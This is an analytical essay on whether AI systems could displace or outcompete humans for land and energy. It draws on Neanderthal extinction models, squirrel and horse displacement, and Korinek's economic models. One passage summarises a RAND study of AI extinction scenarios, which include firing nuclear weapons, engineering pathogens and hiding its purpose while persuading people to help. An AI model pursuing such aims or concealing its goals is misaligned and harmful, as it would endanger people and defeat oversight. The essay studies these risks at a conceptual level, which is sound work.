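Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether a small group of newcomers could have replaced a larger resident population without being more intelligent. They modified the Lotka–Volterra equations to make each population's carrying capacity depend on its culture, roughly the quality of its tools. Larger populations produce more innovations, and better tools let the same land support more people. A population on its own can therefore settle into either of two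 stable states, small with simple tools or large with good ones.

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, give a version in which the number of Neanderthals, N, changes as

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − (N + b·M)/K(Z))

M is the number of modern humans, r is the Neanderthals' growth rate, and b is the competition coefficient. Z is the number of Neanderthals with some useful skill, and their carrying capacity, K(Z), jumps from a low value to a high one once Z is large enough. Modern humans follow a matching equation.

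In an invented example, a valley can support 1,000 people with simple tools or 3,000 with good ones, and b is 0.5 in both directions. The valley holds 1,000 Neanderthals with simple tools when a few dozen modern humans arrive with good ones. The Neanderthals take up the room of 500 modern humans, which leaves room for 2,500, so the modern humans multiply. At 3,000, they would take up the room of 1,500 Neanderthals. The valley has room for only 1,000, so the Neanderthals die out. If b were 0.2, about 420 Neanderthals would survive.

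The newcomers have to keep their better tools while their population is still small, even though small groups have trouble maintaining a complex culture. Gilpin and colleagues found that the newcomers are more likely to eliminate the residents when populations grow faster than culture changes, presumably because the newcomers become numerous before they lose their advantage. Elimination is also more likely if the competition coefficients depend on the cultural gap between the two groups.

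This model is awkward for the second species argument because it describes a displacement between equally intelligent species. But it isn't very reassuring for people either, because a modest lead in something other than intelligence can be enough if it leads to growth that then extends the lead. The model only shows that competition could have eliminated the Neanderthals, and nobody has measured b for two human species that lived 40,000 years ago.

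There is some independent evidence for competition. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches. Wakano and colleagues point out that Neanderthals had repeatedly recovered after earlier bad periods, so climate change alone is a poor explanation for their extinction. *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, in Popular Archaeology, describes simulations in which only competition could account for such a rapid disappearance.

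Other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without any competitive advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assumed that neither species had an advantage and that chance determined which groups survived. In this model, modern humans kept arriving from Africa, but no more Neanderthals arrived to replace the groups that died out, so chance alone eventually eliminated them. Feldman also co-wrote the 2016 competition model, so his own work shows that the same event fits two quite different explanations. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) instead proposes that repeated small immigrations and interbreeding gradually absorbed the Neanderthals into the modern human population.

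There were also few Neanderthals. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) collects estimates of 5,000 to 150,000 for the whole population. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that the dangers facing such a small population might be enough to explain the extinction. These dangers are inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects, which are the difficulties of living in a sparse population, such as finding a mate. Today's human population is more than 50,000 times the highest Neanderthal estimate, so these dangers would matter to us only after an enormous decline.

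Competition with modern humans remains a serious candidate explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and it need not have involved fighting. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) treats direct confrontation between the two species as unsubstantiated, but suggests that the mere presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the most suitable territory. If AI displaced people by occupying land and using energy, the process would resemble this kind of exclusion more than a war.

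### Squirrels and other invasions

American grey squirrels are still displacing the native red squirrel in Britain, where landowners began releasing greys in the 1870s. Greys have already replaced reds in most of England and Wales. They eat much the same food as reds and live at higher densities, and young reds are less likely to survive and settle in woods where greys also live.

Competitive exclusion may not fully explain how grey squirrels replaced red squirrels in Britain, because greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but kills most of the reds that catch it. Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, found that competition alone could not reproduce the decline recorded in Norfolk, while a model that included the virus could. Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2006), in *Disease threats posed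 by alien species*, estimated that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where the virus was present. Greys have also replaced reds in parts of northern Italy with no sign of the virus, so competition alone can displace reds, but slowly.

Disease may also have delayed a displacement. *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone* (2019) proposes that infections help explain why Neanderthals and modern humans remained in contact in the Levant for tens of thousands of years, even though modern humans later replaced Neanderthals elsewhere in only a few thousand.

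People can't catch viruses from AI systems, but industry produces pollution, which machines may tolerate far better than people do. That pollution could harm people more than losing land and energy to AI would.

The red squirrel still lives across much of Europe and northern Asia, so it isn't close to extinction as a species. Reds have returned to parts of Ireland and Scotland where the pine marten, a predator that catches more greys than reds, has recovered. Conservationists have also brought reds back to Anglesey by removing the greys. In both cases the reds depended on a third species stronger than either squirrel, and people displaced by AI might have no equivalent.

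Invasion biologists have looked at many more cases and found that competition alone rarely causes extinction. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species had caused few known extinctions, and that introduced predators and diseases were much more dangerous. Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, linked introduced mammal predators such as cats and rats to 142 modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, or 58 per cent of the total for those groups. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, reported that about 2,000 foreign plant species had established themselves in New Zealand, roughly doubling its flora, while only three native plants had died out.

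These counts should make us much less confident in Moravec's claim that species almost never survive superior competitors. But they may understate the danger, because competition works slowly and most of the records cover only a few centuries. Some of New Zealand's native plants may already be in a decline that will end in extinction.

Biologists usually list habitat loss, one of the main ways people have driven other species extinct, separately from competition. But a farmer who clears a forest takes land and sunlight that the forest's animals needed, often without thinking about them. AI systems that covered farmland with solar panels would be taking land and sunlight from people in a very similar way. So the species that people have displaced by changing the land are a better guide to the danger than the plants of New Zealand, where the newcomers mostly had to fit into the existing landscape.

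### Horses and tractors

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that people would become less important in production in the same way that horses had in farming, where tractors first reduced their role and then eliminated it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors on its farms grew from about 25,000 to more than 4 million.

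The data on tractors replacing horses are good, and nobody seriously doubts the cause. Tractors competed with horses for work rather than food, but a horse's food depended on its work. Suppose a horse cost $100 a year to feed and stable, and a tractor could do the same work for $60. A farmer would then have kept the horse only if it cost less than $60, which was too little to keep it alive. Horses had not become weaker or slower, but their work was no longer worth their subsistence cost, meaning the resources each horse needed for the population to hold steady.

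Horses owned nothing, which weakens the comparison with workers. Once a horse was no longer needed for work, it had no other claim to food. A person who loses a job may still have savings, a house, a pension or relatives who can help, and can vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners. People who own assets that machines make more productive, such as farmland, might even become richer.

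People also controlled the breeding of horses. Farmers who didn't expect to need horses stopped breeding them and sold many of the old ones for slaughter, so the population could fall by almost nine tenths in 45 years. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children, and they don't usually stop because employers won't need the next generation's labor. A human population that lost its income could shrink through poverty, but people would have strong reasons to resist before that happened.

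Horses didn't die out, and the United States now has several million more than in 1960. Most are there because people enjoy riding and keeping them, so their survival depends on the tastes of a more powerful species.

### Machines that can't feed themselves

The economist Blair Fix thinks the comparison with other species is a mistake. On his blog, Economics from the Top Down, he argues that evolution selects for competence, the ability to survive and reproduce, regardless of intelligence. Bacteria live in extreme environments without understanding biochemistry. Most of what keeps a human alive, from digestion to the healing of wounds, also happens without conscious thought and developed over billions of years of trial and error.

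AI systems have none of this. People build their hardware, supply their electricity and repair their servers. If people stopped, Fix writes, ChatGPT would last "a few seconds at best". He doubts that anything but long evolution can produce a machine able to sustain and copy itself, and he puts the existential risk from machines without such a body at "precisely zero".

Fix is right that intelligence alone doesn't make something a competitor, and most discussions of the second species argument say too little about power stations and chip factories. But a population can grow without being able to reproduce unaided. Viruses, which he mentions as an example of competence, use their hosts' cells to copy themselves. Tractors can't refuel, repair or reproduce themselves, yet American farms replaced over 20 million horses and mules with them. Factories built more tractors because farmers paid for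 them, just as companies now pay for more AI instances.

This reply works for decline but not for extinction. Tractors could replace nearly all the horses because people stayed to run the oil wells and factories. If AI replaced people in the same way, it would still need some of them to keep it running, and eliminating them would stop it. To survive human extinction, AI would need machines that can mine, manufacture, generate power and make repairs without human help. Fix's claim that only eons of evolution could produce such machines is much harder to defend. Engineers built aircraft in a few decades without repeating the evolution of birds, and they could automate the human tasks in a supply chain one at a time instead of inventing a self-copying robot in a single step. That would still be an immense project, so his argument is a good reason to think that extinction is further off than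 displacement, but not that its probability is zero.

### Killing people and crowding them out

Eight billion people might be hard to eliminate, even for machines that could do without us. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes how he and two colleagues tested this. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by considering scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change.

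The team expects that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would leave nowhere to live.

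The team therefore gave up its hypothesis but concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause. An AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

I find this fairly convincing about deliberate killing, but most of Vermeer's conditions don't apply to extinction through competition. The passenger pigeon went extinct without anyone planning it, even though it numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century and lived across much of North America. Hunters sold its meat, settlers cleared the forests where it fed and nested, and the last bird died in a zoo in 1914.

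The difference also affects what happens to survivors. Vermeer's few thousand people could revive the species after a single disaster because most of the world would be open to them again. In the competition equations, a small population recovers only if its full-sized competitor leaves it enough resources to grow. If AI systems already occupied the farmland and used the energy, 800,000 survivors might be unable to increase their numbers. Isolation would protect a remote community well against disease but do little against steady habitat loss, because the community would be safe only until somebody wanted its land.

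Unlike the pigeons, people could see a slow loss coming and act while they still controlled the power stations. The danger is that each step might be profitable or convenient for somebody, and that by the time the total loss became obvious, people would no longer have the power to reverse it. Of Vermeer's four requirements, only the requirement that AI be able to carry on without us clearly remains.

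### How far the cases go

The evidence for decline is reasonably strong. Red squirrels and horses each lost most of their numbers in a particular country to a rival that had no hostile intentions. The second species argument doesn't need superior intelligence to predict this kind of decline, since grey squirrels aren't noticeably cleverer than red squirrels and tractors have no intelligence.

The evidence that competition leads to extinction is much weaker. The sparassodonts, one of the cases people use for the analogy, died out mostly before their supposed competitors arrived. Neanderthals are the best example, but their population was tiny and researchers still disagree about why they died out. Where the mechanism is clear, predators, disease, hunting or habitat loss usually killed the last members of a species. I therefore think competition alone could plausibly cause a large fall in human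 numbers or resources, but extinction would need a further reason why no group of people anywhere could keep enough land and energy to live on.

We can't estimate how likely either outcome is from these cases, because people choose them for the displacement that happened. They leave out cases like the 2,000 foreign plants that settled in New Zealand and displaced almost nothing. Also, none of the populations in these cases could own property, make contracts or decide how many of their competitors to build.

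## What happens when people and machines need the same scarce land and energy?

A model by the economist Anton Korinek includes property, which the ecological equations leave out. In it, people and machines need the same land and energy, and what happens to the people depends mostly on who receives the income from the land.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines in the same way. Both absorb resources, supply work, and multiply or dwindle according to how much they absorb. Korinek told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business that electricity does for a machine what food does for a person. By contrast, economists usually count a person's food as consumption, which is the purpose of the economy, and a machine's upkeep as investment, which is a cost of serving that purpose.

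His law of motion for either population is

L_i (next period) = G_i(x_i) · L_i

L_i is the size of population i, where i is either humans (h) or machines (m). x_i is the amount of resources each member uses, and G_i is the factor by which the population multiplies in one period. If G_i is 0.95, for example, a population of 1,000 falls to 950. The subsistence cost, s_i, is the amount of resources at which G_i equals 1, so the population neither grows nor shrinks. It covers food, housing and raising children for people, and electricity, repairs and replacement for machines.

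Korinek counts both populations by the work they can do, so training that doubles a person's abilities has the same effect in his model as adding a second person. His human population therefore differs slightly from a headcount unless abilities stay the same.

Production also needs an irreproducible factor, which he calls T. This is an input, such as land, whose supply is fixed. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a later essay by Korinek, contrasts land and raw materials with computers and robots, which investors can multiply as long as they have the materials. Energy is only partly irreproducible, because companies can build more power stations until they run short of fuel or sites. The owner of an irreproducible factor receives rent, which is income from owning something scarce rather than from working.

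Everything the economy produces goes either to people or to machines. In the long run, it can sustain any pair of populations whose combined subsistence costs equal total output:

s_h·L_h + s_m·L_m = Y

Korinek calls the set of efficient pairs the dynamic Malthusian frontier. At one end is the largest human population the economy can support, with whatever machines help to support it. At the other end is the largest machine population.

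### Two people for every two machines

For his main example, Korinek uses a standard production function:

Y = T^a · (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−a)

Y is output, and A_h and A_m are the productivities of a human and a machine. The bracket adds human and machine work together, so machines can replace people in any job. The exponent a is the share of output that the owners of T receive as rent when markets are competitive. Because 1 − a is less than 1, doubling the work on the same land less than doubles output.

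Korinek gives formulas but no numbers. The figures below are calculated from his formulas with a = 1/3, T = 1, and human productivity and both subsistence costs set to 1.

Without machines, the human population settles at 1 unit, which might stand for 8 billion people. Output is also 1, with two thirds going to wages and one third to rent, so even in this economy people can't live on their wages alone.

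One more machine would add two thirds of its productivity to output and use 1 unit of output for maintenance, so it adds more than it uses only if its productivity is above 1.5. Below that, every machine reduces the number of people the economy can support.

Now let machine productivity be 3, and suppose that people own all the land. They gain by adding machines until the last one produces just enough to cover its upkeep. Effective work is then 8 and output is 4, which supports 2 units of people and 2 of machines. That is twice as many people as without machines, but the human wage has fallen to 1/3 of subsistence, and each person gets the other 2/3 from rent.

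The machines receive just enough to maintain themselves. Korinek says this could mean either that people own the machines along with everything else, or that the machines are free but "broke".

If people lose the rent, their only income is a wage that covers a third of what they need, and they die out. The machines spend the rent on more machines and reach 9 units. By then the wage for human work would be 2/9 of subsistence, so the human population couldn't recover even if a few people survived. The table gives some cases in between.

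| Share of the land people own | People | Machines | Human wage, compared with subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Half | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| 30 per cent | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.24 |
| 10 per cent | 0.4 | 8.1 | 0.23 |
| None | 0 | 9.0 | 0.22 |

People need about 30 per cent of the land to keep their population as large as it was without machines. That share falls as machines become more productive, to about 0.3 per cent at a machine productivity of 30, because the same land then yields far more.

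That last result depends heavily on the example having a single good that serves equally well as food or machine parts, so that better machines can feed more people from each acre. If each person's food took a fixed area of land however cheap the work became, people with 0.3 per cent of the farmland could never number more than 0.3 per cent of the population that all of it could feed. So the least land people could live on depends on how far technology can reduce the land needed for food.

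### Cheap work and more land

The landless people die out for much the same reason as the loser under Tilman's R* rule, with the price of work taking the place of the resource. A person with no other income must earn 1 per unit of work to survive. A machine with a productivity of 3 does three units of work for the same upkeep, so it needs only 1/3 per unit. As machines multiply, they push the price of work down towards 1/3, which is too low for people to live on even though they are as productive as before.

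Under the same formulas, machines could replace people without being more productive, if they somehow owned all the land to begin with. When machine productivity is between 2/3 and 1.5, neither population can live on wages alone while the other owns all the land and fills it, so whichever population owns the land survives and the other dies out. Above 1.5, machines can survive without land, but people still can't.

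More land or energy, perhaps from deserts, the sea floor or space, would keep wages up only while it arrived faster than machines could multiply to use it. Doubling T in the example doubles the final machine population, to 18, and leaves the human wage at 2/9. New resources would, however, make any fixed share that people owned more valuable.

Rent could also matter much more than in the example, where Korinek's production function fixes it at a third of output. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, landowners' share of income rises over time. Working for a living would then bring in less.

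They also suggest that people without land might earn even less than the model's low wage, because an employer can't get useful work from somebody too hungry to do it. A person with rental income can accept a job that pays a third of subsistence, but a person without it would soon be unable to do that job, so employers might not offer it.

### Three conditions for survival

Korinek next asks what happens if machines keep improving at the things only machines do. He returns to the general model, with many goods and no particular production function, and states a proposition that he calls the "Iron Law of Population". Human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

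1. People stay at the human end of the frontier, so machines have no property of their own.
2. Machines have no use for any of the irreproducible factors needed to produce what people consume.
3. Human work is essential to producing something that machines can't do without.

The first condition looks stronger than necessary. In the worked example, people with a tenth of the land are fewer than they were before machines, but they don't die out. As machines improve, the rent from that tenth supports a growing number of them. With many goods, people who kept some farmland could still grow food on it. The danger is that the human share keeps shrinking, which is another reason to ask whether human ownership would last. Korinek states the proposition in his slides without a proof, so it is unclear whether he assumes such shrinkage.

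Keeping the land also protects people, but not their wages. In the example, when people own everything, the human wage as a share of subsistence is 1 divided by machine productivity. At a productivity of 30, the wage is about 3 per cent of subsistence, although the human population is about 138 times as large as it would be without machines.

The second condition is the economic equivalent of zero niche overlap. It is hard to meet because people need more than one scarce resource, and machines or their owners will bid for any that machines can use. If AI systems ran on electricity and had no use for farmland, people would keep their fields but might be unable to afford the power for irrigation pumps and fertiliser factories.

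Human work satisfies the third condition today, because AI systems can't yet maintain themselves. But Korinek says "essential", which is much stronger than useful. Suppose only people can repair a certain kind of transformer, but machines could instead use a design that costs ten times as much. People's work would then be valuable but not essential, and they could never charge more than the extra cost of the other design. Even essential work would keep the human population above zero but wouldn't guarantee billions of jobs. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because it assumes machines can do everything.

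Ordinary gains from trade don't add a fourth condition. Korinek explained in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek* that comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile for both sides but doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earn from it.

### Who would buy the products?

Korinek argues that an economy that impoverished everyone would not have to collapse for lack of customers, and he calls the common objection that it would a fallacy. In the example with 9 units of machines, output is 9. All of it goes to the machines, 6 as payment for work and 3 as rent, and is spent on their upkeep. For example, a mine sells metal to a factory, which sells turbines to a power station, which sells electricity to the mine. Nothing is left unsold, because the income from making the goods is just enough to buy them.

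Anyone or anything that spends creates demand, whether or not it enjoys what it buys. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious, and says an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

Part of today's economy already serves machines in the sense used by Korinek (2019) in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, which counts investment as machine absorption. In the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, human consumption was $13.9 trillion at an annual rate, or 68 per cent of GDP, and investment was $3.6 trillion, or 18 per cent. Korinek thinks the investment figure is far too low as a measure of machine absorption, because companies record much of their spending on software and computing as a running cost. The figure is also too high in one respect,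 because investment includes new houses, which are for people.

The accounts don't show that a machine economy would arise by itself. The people who pay for today's turbines and data centres mostly expect somebody to eventually buy electricity, films or medical advice, and they want to spend the profits. Machines would keep producing for other machines only if the earnings were continually reinvested in more machines. AI systems that own property might do this, and so might companies that reinvest everything they earn.

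Korinek suggests that large technology companies are early examples, because they absorb huge resources to maintain and improve themselves and their shareholders have little control. His January 2018 slides list rising pay for programmers, rising land prices in Silicon Valley and labour's falling share of income as signs that a race between people and machines "may already be happening". These signs are weak evidence, because a boom in any industry raises the price of the workers and land it uses, and economists have several other explanations for the fall in labour's share. A shareholder with no influence over a company can still sell the shares and buy a farm, so what the company accumulates isn't lost to people.

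### Malthus returns

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, think Malthus's account of poverty describes most of history well. People in rich countries escaped this poverty over the past two centuries because production grew faster than population and they chose to have fewer children. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the escape may not be permanent.

Some models of this competition compare how people and AI turn work and resources into goods, and how each turns goods into more workers. AI is gaining on people in the first process. In the second, raising a person takes about as much food and care as it ever did, while the computing power that a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two years. These models imply that if both trends continue and nobody intervenes, people will lose the competition for resources in the long run.

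In this account, most people seem to do well at first. AI systems mainly need scarce things that few people care about, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole gains from cheap goods and trade, although people with the wrong skills already lose income. Later there are so many AI systems that they bid up the price of land and energy. People whose incomes haven't kept pace can afford less and less of either, until their numbers begin to fall.

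Korinek and Stiglitz think this would happen even without starvation if growing numbers of people decided that housing and education were too expensive for them to afford two children.

The competitors could also be enhanced humans. In another of their scenarios, the richest people pay for technology that makes them far more intelligent, earn more as a result, and buy further improvements. Eventually they differ so much from everyone else that the two groups are effectively separate populations, and the unenhanced face the same rising prices. Most families might die out, though humanity would survive in some form.

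Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that resource limits may not hold. Very capable AI systems might find ways around each shortage as it appears, as people have so far done with fossil fuels. That would postpone the later stage, perhaps for a very long time.

### A reservation for people

Korinek's slides from September 2018 list three policies governments could adopt: paying everyone a subsistence income, giving people property that only people may hold, or steering technology in directions that help people. He and Stiglitz doubt that stopping AI would work, because governments might have to halt research long before it became dangerous, and somebody could continue in secret.

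They call the second policy a human "reservation". People already own much of the world's land and other scarce resources. If the law prevented them from selling these to AI systems, they could keep using them however high the price rose. For energy, which people use up, the law would have to grant a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

A ban on sales could protect owners who would otherwise be tempted to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons for this temptation. AI systems may be more patient than people, and they may be able to earn more from the same resource. For example, if a hypothetical plot brings in $1,000 of rent a year forever, an owner who discounts future income at 5 per cent a year values it at $20,000, while a buyer who discounts at 1 per cent values it at $100,000. Both would see a sale at $50,000 as a gain, but the seller's grandchildren, who had no say in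 the sale, would then have to pay rent to live anywhere.

A subsistence income has to rise with the price of land and energy. Suppose keeping one person alive costs $3,000 a year, of which $500 pays for the use of land, and the government pays everyone $4,000. If land rents rise tenfold, the cost becomes $7,500, and the payment is no longer enough to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose adjusting the payment regularly as land and energy prices change.

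There should at least be plenty of money to pay for it. In their model, when machines can do all human work and investors can build as many machines as they like, the long-run gains from better technology go to whoever owns whatever can't be reproduced, such as land. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, whereas taxing machines would mean fewer machines. In the worked example, taxing all rent at 30 per cent and giving the money to people would support the same human population as if people owned 30 per cent of the land.

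All these policies assume that AI systems, and the companies or people behind them, obey the law. Korinek and Stiglitz state this assumption in a footnote, and elsewhere compare people facing a vastly more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

### Do human numbers follow resources?

The model's assumption that people multiply when they have more than they need is plainly wrong for recent history. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, women had about five children each in 1950 and now have a little more than two. The average person's income more than quadrupled over roughly the same period. Two thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is too low to sustain the population without immigration.

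*World Population Prospects 2024*, still the UN's latest set of projections, puts the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Most of the growth until 2054 will come from today's large number of young people, who will have children even if each couple has only two. A rising population over the next thirty years would therefore be weak evidence that resources were plentiful.

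These projections may already be too high. The United Nations projected about 1.046 million births in Turkey for 2026, but Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* reports only 895,374 registered births in 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) cites a UN scenario with lower birth rates, in which the world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

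The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect something close to that lower path. They write, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that world fertility has probably fallen below the replacement level, which no war or pandemic ever caused. They project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years before the UN's projected peak, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Demographers usually put the replacement level at 2.1 children per woman, but it is a little higher for the whole world because in some countries more girls die before they can have children. World fertility is about 2.2, so small errors in the data can change whether it appears to be above or below replacement.

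This has little to do with AI, but it causes a problem for Korinek's definition of subsistence cost as the amount of resources at which a population holds steady. There could easily be two such amounts. A very poor population shrinks because too many people die, a somewhat richer one grows, and a rich one may shrink again because couples want few children. When a population falls, each survivor has more resources. Near the lower amount, this allows the population to recover. Near the upper one, it leads people to have even fewer children, so the population keeps falling. People could then slowly die out even if they owned all the land and energy in the world.

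However, income may not be the cause of falling fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall is concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Europe now has higher fertility than Thailand. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life itself makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. If they are right, once people are out of real poverty, their fertility depends more on customs and prices than on how much they have.

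### Decline by choice and decline by force

In a population at its subsistence limit, people would have more surviving children if they had more food, and some would die or go childless if they had less. A population limited by choice has more than it needs to replace itself but doesn't use the surplus to have more children.

In his 2019 slides, Korinek allows for both. He lists several growth rules for people. In one, the population grows at a fixed rate whatever its income. In another, which he considers relevant to poorer countries, it follows

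N_h (next period) = min(1, x_h/s_h) · (1 + n) · N_h

N_h is the human population, and n is its growth rate when people have enough. s_h is the subsistence income, below which scarcity starts to reduce the population. The first term is 1 as long as each person has at least s_h, so extra income makes no difference.

Suppose that n is −0.10 per generation because people choose small families. The population then shrinks by 10 per cent a generation whether people have ten times the subsistence amount or twice that amount, but by 55 per cent if they have half of it. AI systems could therefore take four fifths of the larger amount without affecting human numbers, and a further loss would then cause a collapse. Because population size would be a poor warning sign of displacement, it would be better to watch what people can afford, especially the poorest, who would reach the subsistence limit first.

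The landless people in the worked example would die out quickly. If their work pays 2/9 of subsistence and n is zero, each generation is 2/9 the size of the one before, and a population of 8 billion falls below one person after 16 generations. A decline caused by people choosing to have fewer children would be much slower. With fertility at 1.8 children per woman and replacement at 2.1, about a fifth of today's population, or roughly 1.8 billion people, would remain after ten generations. With fertility at 1.3, about 68 million would remain. These declines are enormous, but they would take around 300 years, and people could reverse them at any time by having more children, provided the land and energy to raise them were still available.

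The model looks better for people in one respect if they choose to limit their numbers. Malthus's assumption turns nearly all the benefit of machines into more people, when most of it could make people richer. Under that assumption, owners of all the land would double their population at a machine productivity of 3 and stay at subsistence. If their population stayed at 1 unit, each person would have 5/3 of subsistence. At a productivity of 30, each would have about 133 times subsistence.

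Scarcity can affect how many children people choose to have, because parents take prices into account. The Penn Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming* describes work by Fernández-Villaverde on the trade-off between having more children and paying for more schooling for each, and mentions housing costs as another obstacle. According to *UN agency* (2026), the UN Population Fund says population trends reflect both individual choices and whether people have the means to make them freely. If data centres and solar farms made homes more expensive, some couples would have one child instead of two, even if they ate as well as before. Those missing births would count as displacement, but they would be hard to distinguish from births that people would have forgone anyway.

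Over many generations, human numbers might come to follow resources again. Bostrom expected today's small families to be a temporary disequilibrium, because if some groups go on having large families while everyone else shrinks, and their children do the same, those groups eventually make up most of humanity. There is little sign of this so far. Of the 236 countries and territories that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied, 219 have a downward fertility trend of their own, and none of those trends is levelling off. But AI systems might compete with people for centuries, and in that time most people could come to be descended from groups that kept having large families.

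## Could people live by trade or property once machines do the work?

People can get food and housing by selling their work or by owning something that earns an income. In Korinek's worked example, work stops paying enough to live on once machines are productive, and people survive on rent. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people might keep earning good wages even if AI were better than them at everything. Others don't expect wages to support people but do expect the law to protect what people own.

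### Worse at everything, but still employed

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases his case on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job at a lower opportunity cost than somebody else. Opportunity cost is the value of what one could have done instead. Smith describes a venture capitalist who hires a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does, because every hour he spent typing would take an hour away from making deals.

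Smith then replaces the venture capitalist with an AI. One unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose she would produce only $50 as an engineer. If the AI sees the patients and she does the engineering, together they produce $1,050 an hour. If they swap jobs, they produce $2,200. So she should see the patients, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

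This works only because there is too little computing to do both jobs. Smith argues that computing will stay scarce in this sense however cheap it becomes, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of everything AI can make. Each unit of computing then becomes more valuable in its best use. People might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He also notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation.

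*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in the value of labour since the Industrial Revolution to labour's scarcity. Companies could always build more machines, but they couldn't build more workers. If machines could do everything workers do, that scarcity would end, and two centuries of rising wages would be weak evidence about future wages.

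### The energy exception

Smith grants an important exception. People don't need computing, so a shortage of it limits only AI. But people and AI both need energy. If companies could make more computing just by using more energy, Smith writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He compares this to farm companies on the Colorado River, which use most of its water and sometimes leave nearby households short. He also mentions the cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

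Replacing the doctor for an hour takes a fifth of a unit of computing, because the AI is five times as productive. While computing is scarce, that fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so nobody would use it to treat her patients. Now suppose companies can build as much computing as they like for $50 per unit-hour. They keep building until an extra unit earns only $50 an hour in any job. Replacing the doctor for an hour then costs $10, so she can't charge more than that. She still has a comparative advantage and a job, but $10 an hour may not buy enough food and electricity if data centres have pushed up the price of both.

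Smith doubts that energy will ever be the only limit. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing expensive to produce. But the price of computing is better evidence of scarcity than the cost of a factory, because a more expensive factory can also make far more powerful chips. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. The kinds of chip that AI uses have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits.

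He also expects governments to step in before AI starves anybody. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the economic danger is that AI will take so much land and energy that too little remains for people, rather than that it will take all the jobs. Like Korinek, he thinks people's fate depends on scarce land and energy. He now reads his essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, so his optimism about wages depends partly on politics.

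Steve Newman's reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, calls the whole argument "bunk" because its simplifying assumptions don't hold in a world with strong AI. That goes too far, since the doctor keeps her job in both versions of the example. But it is a mistake to infer from this that the job pays enough to live on.

### Paid like a machine

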